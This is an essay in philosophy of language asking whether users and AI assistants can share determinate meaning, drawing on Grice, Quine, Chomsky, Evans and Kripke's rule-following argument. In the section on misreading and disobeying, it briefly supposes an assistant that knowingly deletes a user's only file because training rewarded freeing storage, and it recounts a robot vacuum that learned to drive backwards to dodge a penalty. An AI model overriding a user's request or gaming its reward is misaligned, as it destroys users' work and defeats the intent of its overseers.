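# Whether AI systems and their users can share determinate meaning when intentions are never fully known

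## What does it mean to share the meaning of an instruction?

Two parties share the meaning of an instruction when they count the same actions as carrying it out. Philosophers of language have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether this depends on what the speaker has in mind, how people use the words, or both. The argument now matters in practice because people use ordinary language to instruct AI systems that edit files, send messages and run programs. Nobody can inspect everything a speaker intends by a sentence, so a hearer, human or machine, has to rely on the words, the setting, and the record of what people did and accepted before. It is an open question whether agreement in action based on that evidence is enough for the two sides to mean the same thing.

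A user and an AI system can mean the same thing by an instruction only if it has a determinate meaning. An instruction has determinate meaning if there is a fact about which actions accord with it. It can meet this condition without being precise. "Shut the door" doesn't specify how fast to shut it, but there is still a fact about whether someone has done it.

People wanted machines to follow the sense of a command before today's AI systems existed. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a Quanta Magazine column, recalls an old Lisp computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". After an error, the user typed DWIM and the machine tried to guess the intended command, succeeding surprisingly often.

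### One instruction and two readings

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Delete the old drafts in this folder." On reading A, a draft is old if a later version has superseded it. On reading B, a draft is old if nobody has touched it for a year. In the first twenty folders they work through, both readings pick out the same files, because every superseded draft has also been untouched for a year, and vice versa. The twenty-first folder holds a draft untouched for a year that is the only copy of its text. The assistant should delete this draft on reading B but keep it on reading A.

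People use "what the instruction means" for several things that can differ, including what the words mean in the language and what the speaker intends by them on this occasion. Linguists study the first as semantics and much of the second as pragmatics. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives the example of someone who pounds nails into an expensive coffee table while a bystander yells "What are you doing?!" Taken literally, the question is a request for a description of the activity, but the bystander wants to know why the person is doing it and wants them to stop.

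The hearer's reading of an instruction is what the hearer takes the speaker to ask for. The assistant's reading can simply be the way of sorting files that determines what it deletes, whether or not it understands anything. The user and the assistant share a meaning if its reading matches what she intends, even if her words mean something else. If she types "drafts" when she means "duplicates" and the assistant works out the slip, they still share the meaning of the instruction.

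### Ambiguity, vagueness, underdetermination and indeterminacy

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which can mean the animal or the club. Ambiguity is easy to confuse with a lack of detail. The phrase "filet mignon" has one meaning but leaves open whether the meat is raw or cooked. A diner who gets it raw at a restaurant will fairly complain that this is not what he meant, while a customer at a butcher's shop will not. In many disputes over instructions, the words are likewise unambiguous, and the setting should have supplied the missing detail.

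A word is vague when it has borderline cases. A newborn is a child and a hundred-year-old is not, but there is no particular day on which a person stops being a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* contrasts this with ambiguity, which a speaker can settle within ordinary language by saying which sense she had in mind. She cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because English has no such sense. Hearers would take her to be adapting the word to a special purpose. "Old" in the running example is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean "former", as in "my old address", and reading A relies on that sense. Reading B uses the sense "aged", which is vague, and adds a one-year cutoff that is not part of the word's meaning in English. So a user who means B relies on the hearer to work out the cutoff as well as choose the right sense.

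Underdetermination concerns evidence. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who has spent ten dollars on apples that cost one dollar each and oranges that cost two. We can infer that they didn't buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the shopping bag would settle it. Similarly, the evidence from the first twenty folders fits both hypotheses, A and B, and a further fact may decide between them.

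The meaning of a phrase is indeterminate when no further fact could settle it. Take the phrase "the same person". It might mean "has the same body" or "has the same memories", and in ordinary life the two always go together. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. The man in the prince's bed is the prince if the phrase is about bodies, and the cobbler if it is about memories. Either answer fits everything anyone has ever said with the phrase, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine saw no need to choose between them. He extended the doubt to all language, arguing that rival translations of any language can fit all the facts equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this doubt constitutive, because Quine claims that there is no determinate meaning to know, rather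 than that meaning is hard to find out.

People can easily declare a question indeterminate too soon. Anatomists can locate where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question sounds unanswerable. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded that nobody should close an inquiry by declaring that there is nothing to find. That is a sound warning, but it seems too strong as a rule for all cases, since nobody is looking for the smallest number of grains that makes a heap.

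Which of these problems arises in folder 21 depends on the user. She may have had the superseded drafts in mind all along, and say at once when she sees the file, "No, keep that." In that case the evidence underdetermined her meaning, and her remark settles it. Or she may never have thought about sole copies, and could decide either way. Charles Sanders Peirce described this possibility in a 1902 dictionary entry. He called a statement vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker, had she considered some state of things, would have counted it as allowed or excluded. The uncertainty must arise because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the hearer is ignorant of something. Her answer in folder 21 is then a decision rather than a report of what she had meant. But the assistant may get the same words from her in both cases.

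### Meaning from intention and meaning from use

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the first of the two rival pictures its classic form in a 1957 article. On his account, what a speaker means depends on the effect she intends to have on her hearer and how she intends to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. For a request, the intended effect is an action, so a user who means A intends the assistant to delete the superseded drafts, to recognise that she wants this, and to do it partly for that reason. She means A because of her intention, and her words help the hearer recognise it. Her words also limit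 what she can sensibly intend. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, no reasonable speaker says "I know where the keys are" to convey that ostriches are flightless, since she could not expect anyone to understand.

The rival, behavioural account holds that the ways people use words and respond to them fix what the words mean. Quine held that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what an observer could gather from people's overt behaviour. The philosopher Robert Brandom, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* outlines, begins with the difference between good and bad inferences, which he understands as a difference between appropriate and inappropriate things to do. If the people in an office treat it as appropriate to infer "so there is a newer one" from "that draft is old", they use "old" in line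 with A. This account does not rely on anything hidden in anyone's head, which makes it attractive where one party is a machine. Critics reply, as Grice concluded, that some of what people regularly do with a sentence is no part of its meaning. For example, "He has not been convicted of a crime yet" usually suggests that the man is guilty of something, but a speaker can add that she does not mean to suggest this without contradicting herself.

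On Grice's account, communication succeeds when the hearer recognises the speaker's intention. That is a problem if nobody ever fully knows a speaker's intentions. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to delete some drafts, and both the wording and the first twenty folders are consistent with the user meaning superseded drafts or untouched ones. The assistant could delete the right files in all twenty folders without recognising which the user meant, and neither would notice.

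A follower of Grice can plausibly reply that people share meaning without fully knowing each other's intentions, because they infer those intentions as the best explanation of what was said. When a driver says that she is low on petrol and her companion mentions a station around the corner, she concludes that he thinks it is open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. An assistant that supposes the user is tidying up and doesn't want to lose work has a similar reason not to delete the only copy. This account covers most ordinary conversation, but it makes shared meaning depend on a guess about purposes. When two purposes explain a request equally well, the inference cannot settle which one the user has.

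Stephen Schiffer showed in 1972 that a speaker can meet Grice's conditions for meaning while deceiving her listener. Alice wants Bob out of the room, so she sings in a raucous voice. She wants him to leave because he sees that she wants him gone, but she also wants him to think that she is counting on the noise alone to drive him out. Schiffer judged that she does not *mean* that he should leave, and concluded that none of the intentions that make up meaning can be hidden. He required common knowledge, in which each party knows of the intention, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people can have common knowledge without working through each step if they both learn something in a way that also shows them that both have learned it, as when they watch the same file vanish from a shared screen. In the folder example, if the assistant cannot tell whether the user means A or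 B, her intention is not common knowledge, so by Schiffer's definition she has not meant A to the assistant. Grice disagreed with the requirement. On his view she has meant A, though the assistant may be unable to find out.

Neither version helps if the user's intention doesn't extend to folder 21, because then even a perfect mind-reader would find nothing that covers the sole copy. The twenty folders are a problem for the use picture too, because past use fits A and B equally well. This is a small instance of what philosophers call the rule-following problem, the problem of explaining what makes it true that a speaker follows one rule and not another that fits all past uses.

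### How developers make a language model, and who instructs it

The assistant in the example runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, using a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the words that did come next receive a higher probability. The model comes to rate "newspapers" as more probable than "Thursday" after "she threw out the old". No one enters a definition of "old", so whatever the model has of the word's meaning at this point comes from text in which people used it.

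A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and it may answer a request with a list of similar requests. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good responses and on feedback. People or other models compare its answers, or a program checks whether it completed a task correctly, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to favour responses that scored well. Many developers also describe how the model should behave in a constitution or model spec, and some use that document in training. The result is a learned model, whose behaviour comes from data and feedback rather than handwritten rules. Kennington warns against assuming that such models capture meaning in the way people do. The folder example also applies to this kind of training. If A and B coincide in every example and every graded answer, the training signal contains nothing that separates them, whatever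 the developer intended.

Several parties instruct the finished system. The developer does so through training and the written document. A business that builds a product on the model adds its own standing instructions, usually in a text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user may never see. The user then types her request. One party's instructions can affect how another's are interpreted. Suppose the business that runs the file store has written, "Clear out material older than twelve months." That line favours B, and the user who means A does not know it exists. More than one speaker's intentions might now settle what "old" means, and these speakers have never communicated with each other.

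### Misreading and disobeying

Suppose the user meant A, and the only copy in folder 21 is gone. The assistant may have sorted by B, in which case it misread her and the two failed to share the meaning of the instruction. Or it may have understood her and deleted the file anyway, perhaps because its training had rewarded it for freeing up storage. That is disobedience, which may well be more alarming than a misreading, but they still shared the meaning of the instruction, because the assistant had to understand the request to disobey it. They also share the meaning when the assistant understands the request but refuses it, or when it picks out the right files and then runs a faulty command.

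Some well-known stories of machines behaving in unintended ways fit neither description. The Quanta columnist describes a programmer who attached a neural network to his robot vacuum cleaner, rewarding it for speed and penalizing it whenever the front bumper hit something. The vacuum learned to drive backwards. It was trained on a score, with no verbal instructions, so the behavior can't have come from misinterpreting words.

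We can't tell from a missing file which of these things happened, or from twenty correct folders that none of them did. If the user means A and the assistant sorts by B, the assistant still gets everything right through folder 20. Grice would say that they already differ at that point, because the user intends one thing and the assistant has taken her to intend another. Someone who thinks behaviour fixes meaning has to either find the difference in what each of them would do with a file like the one in folder 21 or say that they don't differ yet.

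## Does a speaker's behaviour fix what the speaker means?

A behavioural account of meaning can count what people would do as well as what they have done. The user may never open folder 21, but there can still be a fact about what she would say if she saw the only copy there. Philosophers call such a readiness to act a disposition. In *Translation and Meaning*, the second chapter of his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine took into account all of a speaker's dispositions to speak and argued that they still leave room for incompatible accounts of what the speaker means.

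### The linguist's evidence

Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people no outsider has ever contacted, with no interpreters or related languages to help him. Quine called this task radical translation. The linguist's only evidence is what he can observe of a speaker's surroundings, words and actions. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

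To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Just listening isn't enough. Suppose three sentences of the language mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so the linguist doesn't learn that she would have agreed to the other two.

To do this, he needs to recognise yes and no. If the usual replies are "Evet" and "Yok", he can repeat the speaker's own remarks back to her. The reply he mostly gets probably means yes, since people mostly agree with what they have just said. He may have to give up this guess later if the translations he bases on it go badly.

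The linguist also needs to know what prompted the answer. If the sentence means that someone is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker will assent to it all day, whether or not there is a rabbit in front of her. So the linguist shows her one scene, asks, and gets a no, then shows her another scene, asks again, and gets a yes. The change of scene prompted the yes. Quine defined the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as the class of all stimulations that would prompt assent in this way. The negative stimulus meaning is the class of those that would prompt dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of the two. A stimulation here is a pattern of light that reaches the eye over a short period, along with whatever reaches the other senses. Quine chose stimulations over rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. Many stimulations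 belong to neither class, and the sight of the sole copy may be one of them for a user who has never thought about sole copies.

"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the same stimulations prompt assent to both, and likewise for dissent. The linguist may be wrong about whether they do, but Quine held that there is a fact of the matter. The same kind of questioning lets the linguist identify the words for "not", "and" and "or", and the sentences that speakers would accept whatever they saw. Up to this point, the linguist faces only the normal uncertainty of generalising from samples.

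### From sentences to words

Quine's doubt begins when the linguist moves from the complete remark "Gavagai" to the word "gavagai". The word might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to undetached parts of rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is in view, a stage of it and some of its parts are too, so all three readings fit the same stimulus meaning. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it.

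The linguist might point at a rabbit, point at it again a minute later, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. A "yes" would suggest that "gavagai" applies to lasting rabbits rather than momentary stages of rabbits, but only if he has guessed correctly which expression in the speaker's language means "is the same as". If that expression means "is a stage of the same animal as", a speaker whose word applies to stages will also say yes.

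Quine called guesses of this kind analytical hypotheses. The linguist cuts what he hears into short recurring segments, treats them as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions so that the resulting translations agree with everything he has learned about whole sentences. The resulting dictionary and grammar give an English translation for every sentence of the language, and together they are what Quine meant by a translation manual. Most of these translations can't be checked independently and rest on the hypotheses alone. Quine argued that finding no evidence against the hypotheses in these cases doesn't support them, because no such evidence was possible.

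Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit all of the speech dispositions of everyone concerned and still translate countless sentences incompatibly. The translations would differ by more than paraphrase. In *Replies*, Quine (1968) wrote that one translator would reject the other's translation. On his view, nothing makes either manual the correct one.

### Three files and a proxy function

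This conclusion combines two claims that Quine came to treat separately. Inscrutability of reference is the claim that two translations may assign different objects to a sentence's words without changing what the whole sentence says. Indeterminacy of whole sentences is the bolder claim that correct translation manuals can differ even over what the whole sentence says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine thought he had a "trivial proof" of inscrutability of reference, but in some late works he called the claim about whole sentences a "conjecture".

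The proof uses a proxy function, a rule that pairs each object with another. Suppose a folder holds three files, a, b and c, and the names "a", "b" and "c" refer to them in the ordinary way. Only a and b are drafts. Let the function f send a to b, b to c, and c to a. On the shifted scheme, every name refers to the proxy of the file it ordinarily names, and "is a draft" is true of exactly the proxies of the drafts, which are b and c.

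| Sentence | Ordinary scheme | Shifted scheme | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a is a draft" | file a is one of a and b | file b is one of b and c | true |
| "b is a draft" | file b is one of a and b | file c is one of b and c | true |
| "c is a draft" | file c is not one of a and b | file a is not one of b and c | false |

The result holds beyond these particular files. I(n) is the object that a name n ordinarily refers to, and I(P) is the set of objects that a predicate P is ordinarily true of. On the shifted scheme, n refers to f(I(n)), and P is true of exactly those objects f(x) for which x is in I(P). Since f never gives two objects the same proxy, f(I(n)) is one of those objects exactly when I(n) is in I(P). So "n is P" has the same truth value on both schemes.

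Relations work the same way. If a is newer than b, the shifted relation holds between their proxies, b and c, so "a is newer than b" stays true. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because these depend only on the truth values of the parts. Every file is the proxy of exactly one file, so "something is a draft", "everything is a draft" and "there are exactly two drafts" also keep their truth values.

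The names and the predicate have to shift together. If only the names shifted, "b is a draft" would become the false claim that file c is a draft. The user could not rule out the shifted scheme by explaining herself, because it also reinterprets the words of her explanation. For physical objects, Quine suggested a proxy function that sends each thing to its complement in space and time, which is roughly everything except that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman and her family dog. Asking her whether she means the dog or everything else won't help, because her answer can be reinterpreted in the same way.

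Inscrutability of reference doesn't stop an instruction from having determinate meaning. In "Delete a", for example, "a" refers to file b on the shifted scheme, but "delete" shifts too, and is true of the assistant and file b exactly when the assistant removes file a. So on both schemes, the assistant carries out the instruction by removing file a, not file b. The two readings of "old drafts", however, call for different actions in folder 21, so no shift of this kind turns one into the other.

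### The weaker case for whole sentences

If whole sentences were indeterminate, two translation manuals could fit everything a speaker would ever say and still give her sentences different meanings. Quine never produced such a pair, explaining that scholars know each language through a single tradition of translation and that a real rival would require translating the whole language a second time. Instead, he argued that a manual must translate far more sentences than a linguist can check against observable circumstances. His clearest example is "Neutrinos lack mass". Someone translating this into the language of people without physics would have to coin words or stretch old ones, and it is hard to see what in those people's present habits of speech would make one way of doing so correct.

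Markus Werning used a theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges to try to show that the checkable sentences fix more than Quine thought. If two words are synonymous exactly when swapping them never changes the meaning of a sentence, then the meanings of all the sentences in a language settle which of its words are synonymous. *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?* (Kupffer 2008) illustrates this with a toy language of two names and two predicates. Whichever name is used, a sentence with one predicate stands for an apple and a sentence with the other stands for a pear, so the names are synonymous and the predicates are not.

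But the result holds only for that small language. We could add a third predicate that forms a sentence about a plum when combined with one name and a sentence about a cherry when combined with the other. The names would then differ in meaning, although the original four sentences would keep their meanings. Kupffer therefore argues that even if we know everything about the sentences that report observable things, we can't work out from them which words are synonymous in the full language, let alone which of its other sentences are.

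The theorem doesn't refute Quine, but that doesn't show he was right. A translation manual has to preserve the links between sentences and observable circumstances. It also has to preserve the links among sentences, since accepting one makes a speaker more or less likely to accept others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this second requirement is the weak point in arguments from the scarcity of observational evidence, because it is unclear whether two manuals could preserve both kinds of link and still differ. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, found no good argument on either side and guessed that the degree of indeterminacy is probably not very high, which Quine's thought experiment doesn't rule out.

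### Chomsky's comparison with physics

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had described only ordinary underdetermination. Physical theories also go beyond the data, and physicists don't conclude that there is no fact about which theory is right. Chomsky thought linguists should be allowed tentative theories too. Quine had called it a genuine hypothesis that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" share a stimulus meaning, unlike the analytical hypotheses about words. Chomsky (1969), in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, replied that investigators postulate a set of dispositions on the basis of evidence, just as they postulate a grammar. He saw no good reason to call one hypothesis genuine and not the other.

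Quine agreed that rival translation manuals can fit all possible observations of speech, just as rival physical theories can fit all possible observations of nature. But he held that we have no higher standard by which to judge our best theory of nature, so we can usually assert what it implies without adding "according to our physics". Translation takes place within that theory. Even if our physics were true and covered every particle in the speaker's brain, Quine thought that two rival manuals might still fit all the physical facts. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every factual difference involves a physical difference. So if no physical difference favours one manual over the other, there is no fact about which is correct.

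The drafts example is different because a user who would stop the assistant at folder 21 differs physically from one who would let it go on. So there is a fact about which reading the user means, even though the first twenty folders don't reveal it.

Quine's reply clarifies his thesis but does little to support it. For there to be no fact about which manual is correct, both must fit all the physical facts, and he later called this a conjecture in the case of whole sentences. A follower of Chomsky can say that knowledge of a language is a state of the brain, and that the details of this state may favour one manual.

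In *Translation and Meaning*, Quine granted that a bilingual's nerves might contain a definite pairing of the sentences of her two languages. But he replied that another bilingual could have an incompatible pairing and still speak each language in just the same way. If so, we could learn from their brains which pairing each of them uses, but not which is correct. This reply is reasonable for translation between languages. It seems less convincing for a person with only one language, whose brain might still organise that language in one particular way.

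### Indeterminacy at home

Quine thought the problem arises with our neighbours as well as with remote peoples. When a neighbour says "rabbit", we take her to mean what we mean by it, and this works so smoothly that we don't notice we are translating. He wrote that someone perverse and ingenious enough could devise other hypotheses that credit her with bizarre views and still fit everything she would say. The example of the three files already shows that the problem of reference arises within a single language, since the proof doesn't involve a second one.

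Quine didn't infer that neighbours fail to understand each other. He thought communication succeeds when conversation runs smoothly, people can often predict each other's reactions, and what they say is coherent and plausible. He later traced this agreement to shared standards of similarity. He was criticizing the theory that people communicate successfully because each sentence expresses a definite idea in the mind. *Translation and Meaning* already says that this theory makes people feel a bilingual must know the uniquely right translation. In a 1987 remark quoted in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, he described radical translation as a critique of "the uncritical notion of meanings" and of "introspective semantics".

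The philosopher John Searle thought that speakers' knowledge of what they themselves mean refutes the argument. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), he insisted that he knows whether he means a rabbit or an undetached rabbit part. If behaviour can't show the difference, meaning involves more than behaviour. Yoes reports a related complaint from other critics, that the indeterminacy of translation is no surprise once someone has assumed behaviourism.

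Quine answered that we take our words at face value in our own language. Searle can truly say, "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits." But the sentence is also true on a shifted scheme, because the scheme changes the reference of "rabbit" both where he mentions the word and where he uses it. So this sentence can't express the knowledge Searle claims to have. Searle could say that he has the knowledge anyway, however anyone interprets his sentences. I doubt that either side can persuade the other here, since they disagree about whether a speaker's awareness of her own meaning counts as evidence.

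If Searle is right, something other than a speaker's behaviour fixes what she means, and a hearer who has only her behaviour to go on can't check what that meaning is. This does no harm when the choice is between rabbits and rabbit parts, because the hearer will respond correctly whichever the speaker means.

### Do grammar and more evidence leave one manual?

In *Identity and Predication* (1975), Gareth Evans, a British philosopher of language, looked for the missing constraint in how speakers combine a word like "gavagai" with other predicates. Suppose they assent to "White gavagai?" when they see a white rabbit, but dissent when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts and the colour word simply meant "white", they should assent in both cases, because the brown rabbit's tail is a white rabbit part.

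A defender of the rival reading can say that the colour word means "part of a white animal", but people also call huts and clouds white, so this reading needs further changes. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words. What speakers say about white rabbits depends on where the whole rabbit begins and ends. A defender of the rival reading has to use that boundary repeatedly while denying that the speakers have a word for a whole rabbit.

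Quine had already given a partial reply in 1960. He wrote that linguists prefer to take short words as referring to conspicuous wholes, and that this is a sensible policy as long as nobody mistakes it for a law about how people speak. Proxy functions give him a better reply. They reinterpret every predicate at once, so if something is both white and a draft, both reinterpreted predicates are true of its proxy. Evans's evidence about how predicates combine therefore counts against reinterpreting one word at a time, but it can't rule out reinterpreting all of them together.

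Evans's point about explanation remains. To find out which files the shifted word "draft" is true of, an interpreter first has to find the drafts and then apply f. The shifted scheme is therefore more complicated, and it explains nothing extra. Quine himself held that simplicity is a good reason to choose one scientific theory over another, so it isn't obvious why it should count for nothing in a theory of meaning. Evans seems to me to have the better argument here, at least if the study of meaning belongs to psychology.

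Daniel Dennett accepted Quine's point in principle but doubted that it matters much in practice. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he presents a small crossword puzzle with two solutions. Both fit the grid and the clues, and nothing makes one of them the real solution. But such puzzles are hard to construct, even when tiny, because each letter has to fit two words at once. A language has far more constraints than a crossword, so an interpreter who finds one translation manual that works can expect never to find another.

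A Quinean can reply that failing to find a second solution doesn't show that none exists. Quine also had his own explanation of why linguists never meet a rival manual: they share habits and practical limits that lead them to the same choices. The reply is logically correct, but it gives us no reason to expect a rival. Dennett's point is strong against the indeterminacy of whole sentences, where nobody has produced a rival manual, but it has no force against inscrutability of reference, because a proxy function mechanically gives a second scheme of reference for any language, however many sentences the scheme has to fit.

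### Carrying the argument over to learned models

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies the argument to neural networks. One of his examples is an image classifier that confused wolves with snowy landscapes because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Another is a system that added a human arm whenever someone asked for a picture of a dumbbell, because a person was holding every dumbbell in its training images. Demichelis puts the network in the position of Quine's linguist, with "wolf" as the foreign word. On his account, the network faces the inscrutability of reference and may continue to treat the word as referring to snow.

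I don't think these examples show what Demichelis takes them to show. A rabbit can't appear without undetached rabbit parts, but snow can appear without a wolf, so a few photographs of wolves on grass and of empty snowfields would separate the two readings of "wolf". A photograph of a dumbbell on the floor would likewise show that "dumbbell" doesn't include the arm. The training photographs underdetermined the word, and more photographs would settle it. Demichelis nearly concedes this when he says that the error persists as long as nothing indicates otherwise. His version of the rabbit case has the same fault. He suggests that "gavagai" might mean the ears or the whole head, but a linguist could test that with a rabbit whose head is down a burrow. The snow example also doesn't support his conclusion that any hope of fully explaining such systems is undoubtedly in vain.

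Quine's argument about reference also applies to image classifiers. Someone could say that a classifier's label "wolf" refers to undetached wolf parts rather than whole wolves, and no photograph would prove them wrong. But the same is true when a person uses the word, and the choice of interpretation doesn't change what the classifier does.

Testers have some advantages over the field linguist. They can return a model to exactly the same state and show it thousands of scenes, while the linguist has one informant, who remembers the last question and may be getting tired. But testers can also be worse off, because Quine's firmest translations are of sentences that speakers connect directly with what they see and hear, and a model that receives only text has no such sentences. An assistant that can open folders and check their contents is closer to Quine's speaker, though it too gets the results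 as text.

Someone raising Quine's problem about whole sentences for a model would need two interpretations that match everything it would output for every possible input but still differ over what its sentences say. Nobody has produced such a pair for a human language, and the examples from image classifiers are not such pairs. For instructions, the user's own dispositions also help settle what she means. If she would look at each result and say honestly whether it is what she asked for, the answer she would give about folder 21 separates reading A from reading B, whatever manual anyone uses to translate her. But she has such dispositions only for results that she can see and would have a settled view on.

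## Does past agreement fix how a rule applies to new cases?

If the user would say "No, keep that" on seeing the only copy in folder 21, it is natural to think she meant reading A all along. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what makes one way of applying a rule to a new case the right one when every past case fits several. The American philosopher Saul Kripke later turned this question into an argument that nothing about a person makes it true that she meant one rule rather than another.

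### The pupil who adds two

In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher trains a pupil to write out number series. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and he passes every test up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, but he points to the series and says, "But I went on in the same way." Repeating the old examples won't help, because they are consistent with what he wrote. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

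The teacher can reply that she meant him to write 1002. But she didn't think of that step when she gave the order, let alone of writing 100036 after 100034. She may say that she meant him to write the next number but one each time, and that all the steps follow from this. Wittgenstein answers that the question is what follows from that sentence. He doesn't deny that she already knew she wanted 1002, but he thinks this means only that she would have said "1002" if asked, much as a man might say he would have jumped in if his friend had fallen into the water.

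Adding a second rule to explain the first doesn't help either. A walker who could take a sign-post to point the opposite way could also misread a notice about how to read sign-posts. If any action can be interpreted as following a rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, so saying that an action follows the rule no longer means anything. Wittgenstein thought this paradox rested on a misunderstanding, because there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it. This grasp shows in what people call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. Walkers go by sign-posts because they have been trained to and because there is a custom of using them.

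### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* restates the problem in terms of addition. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5, because in the past she meant a different function, called quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
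- x quus y = 5, otherwise

She can't refute him by pointing to her past sums. She once worked out that 55 + 55 is 110, but 55 quus 55 is also 110. She has only ever added numbers below 57, and for those numbers quus is defined to give the same answer as addition.

The choice of 57 is arbitrary. A person has done only finitely many sums, so some number N is larger than every number she has added. If N replaces 57 in the definition of quus, the resulting function agrees with addition on every sum she has done. Any number larger than N would also work, so infinitely many rival functions fit her record.

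Hardly anyone believes that people mean quus when they say "plus". The lecture notes *Kripkenstein* describe a student who buys two textbooks for $68 and $57 and says to himself that he owes a total of $5. He has plainly said something false, but his statement would have been true if he had meant quus, which gives 5 for these numbers. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks which fact about the student makes his word "plus" stand for addition.

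Kripke's sceptic also allows the speaker perfect memory and full access to her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why this matters. If she can't find the fact even under these conditions, the sceptic can conclude that there is no such fact, not just that she doesn't know it. Searle had complained that Quine ignored the speaker's own awareness of what she means, but Kripke's sceptic lets her consult it. She may find a feeling or a mental picture that goes with "plus", but neither settles the answer to 68 plus 57 unless something also settles how to apply the feeling or picture.

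She might say instead that she learned a procedure, such as counting out two piles of marbles and then counting them all together. The sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting for all the piles she has dealt with and gives 5 for larger ones. A more advanced method, such as adding column by column, uses other words and symbols that he can reinterpret in the same way. *Kripkenstein* also points out that many people mean addition by "+" without being able to state a method for it.

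If no fact made her mean addition yesterday, no fact makes her mean it today, and the same goes for every other word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes his own solution, which relies on agreement within a speech community. Others have kept looking for a fact that determines what a speaker means.

### Two demands on an answer

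For Kripke, such a fact must determine the right answer to every addition problem, however large the numbers: 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, 125 for 68 + 57, and so on. It must also show why the woman is justified in answering 125, rather than just guessing.

Most philosophers accept the demand for right applications, but they disagree about what the demand for justification involves. On a strong reading, anyone who means addition is obliged to answer 125, whether or not she will. Critics such as Anandi Hattiangadi accept that meaning makes some answers correct and others incorrect, but deny that this alone obliges a speaker to give the correct ones. Crispin Wright takes the demand to be about self-knowledge. People generally know what they mean without studying their past behaviour, and an answer to the sceptic should explain how.

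Even the modest reading matters for instructions. A developer might correctly predict that an assistant will delete the only copy in folder 21, but that wouldn't show that the user asked for it to be deleted.

### Dispositions and their limits

The most popular answer is that the woman means addition because she is disposed to give the sum. As of yesterday she had never considered 68 + 57, but if asked, she would have said 125. This rules out the original version of quus. It also seems to settle the case of folder 21, provided the user would have said "keep it".

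Kripke replied that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers, which makes everything she would ever say fit both functions.

Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never occur. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it could not be taken there intact. Similarly, the woman's answer for enormous numbers could be the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses.

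Paul Boghossian objected that the two cases differ. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion. Blackburn's reply also assumes that she uses a particular procedure, which is already a case of following a rule.

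Boghossian's objection is strong for arithmetic, where a single word covers numbers too large for anyone to grasp. It has less force for the drafts, because a user could look at any one of ten million files and say whether to keep it, even though she couldn't look through them all. The objection regains its force when a single case is too much for her to judge, such as whether a change to a huge program has left the rest of it working as before.

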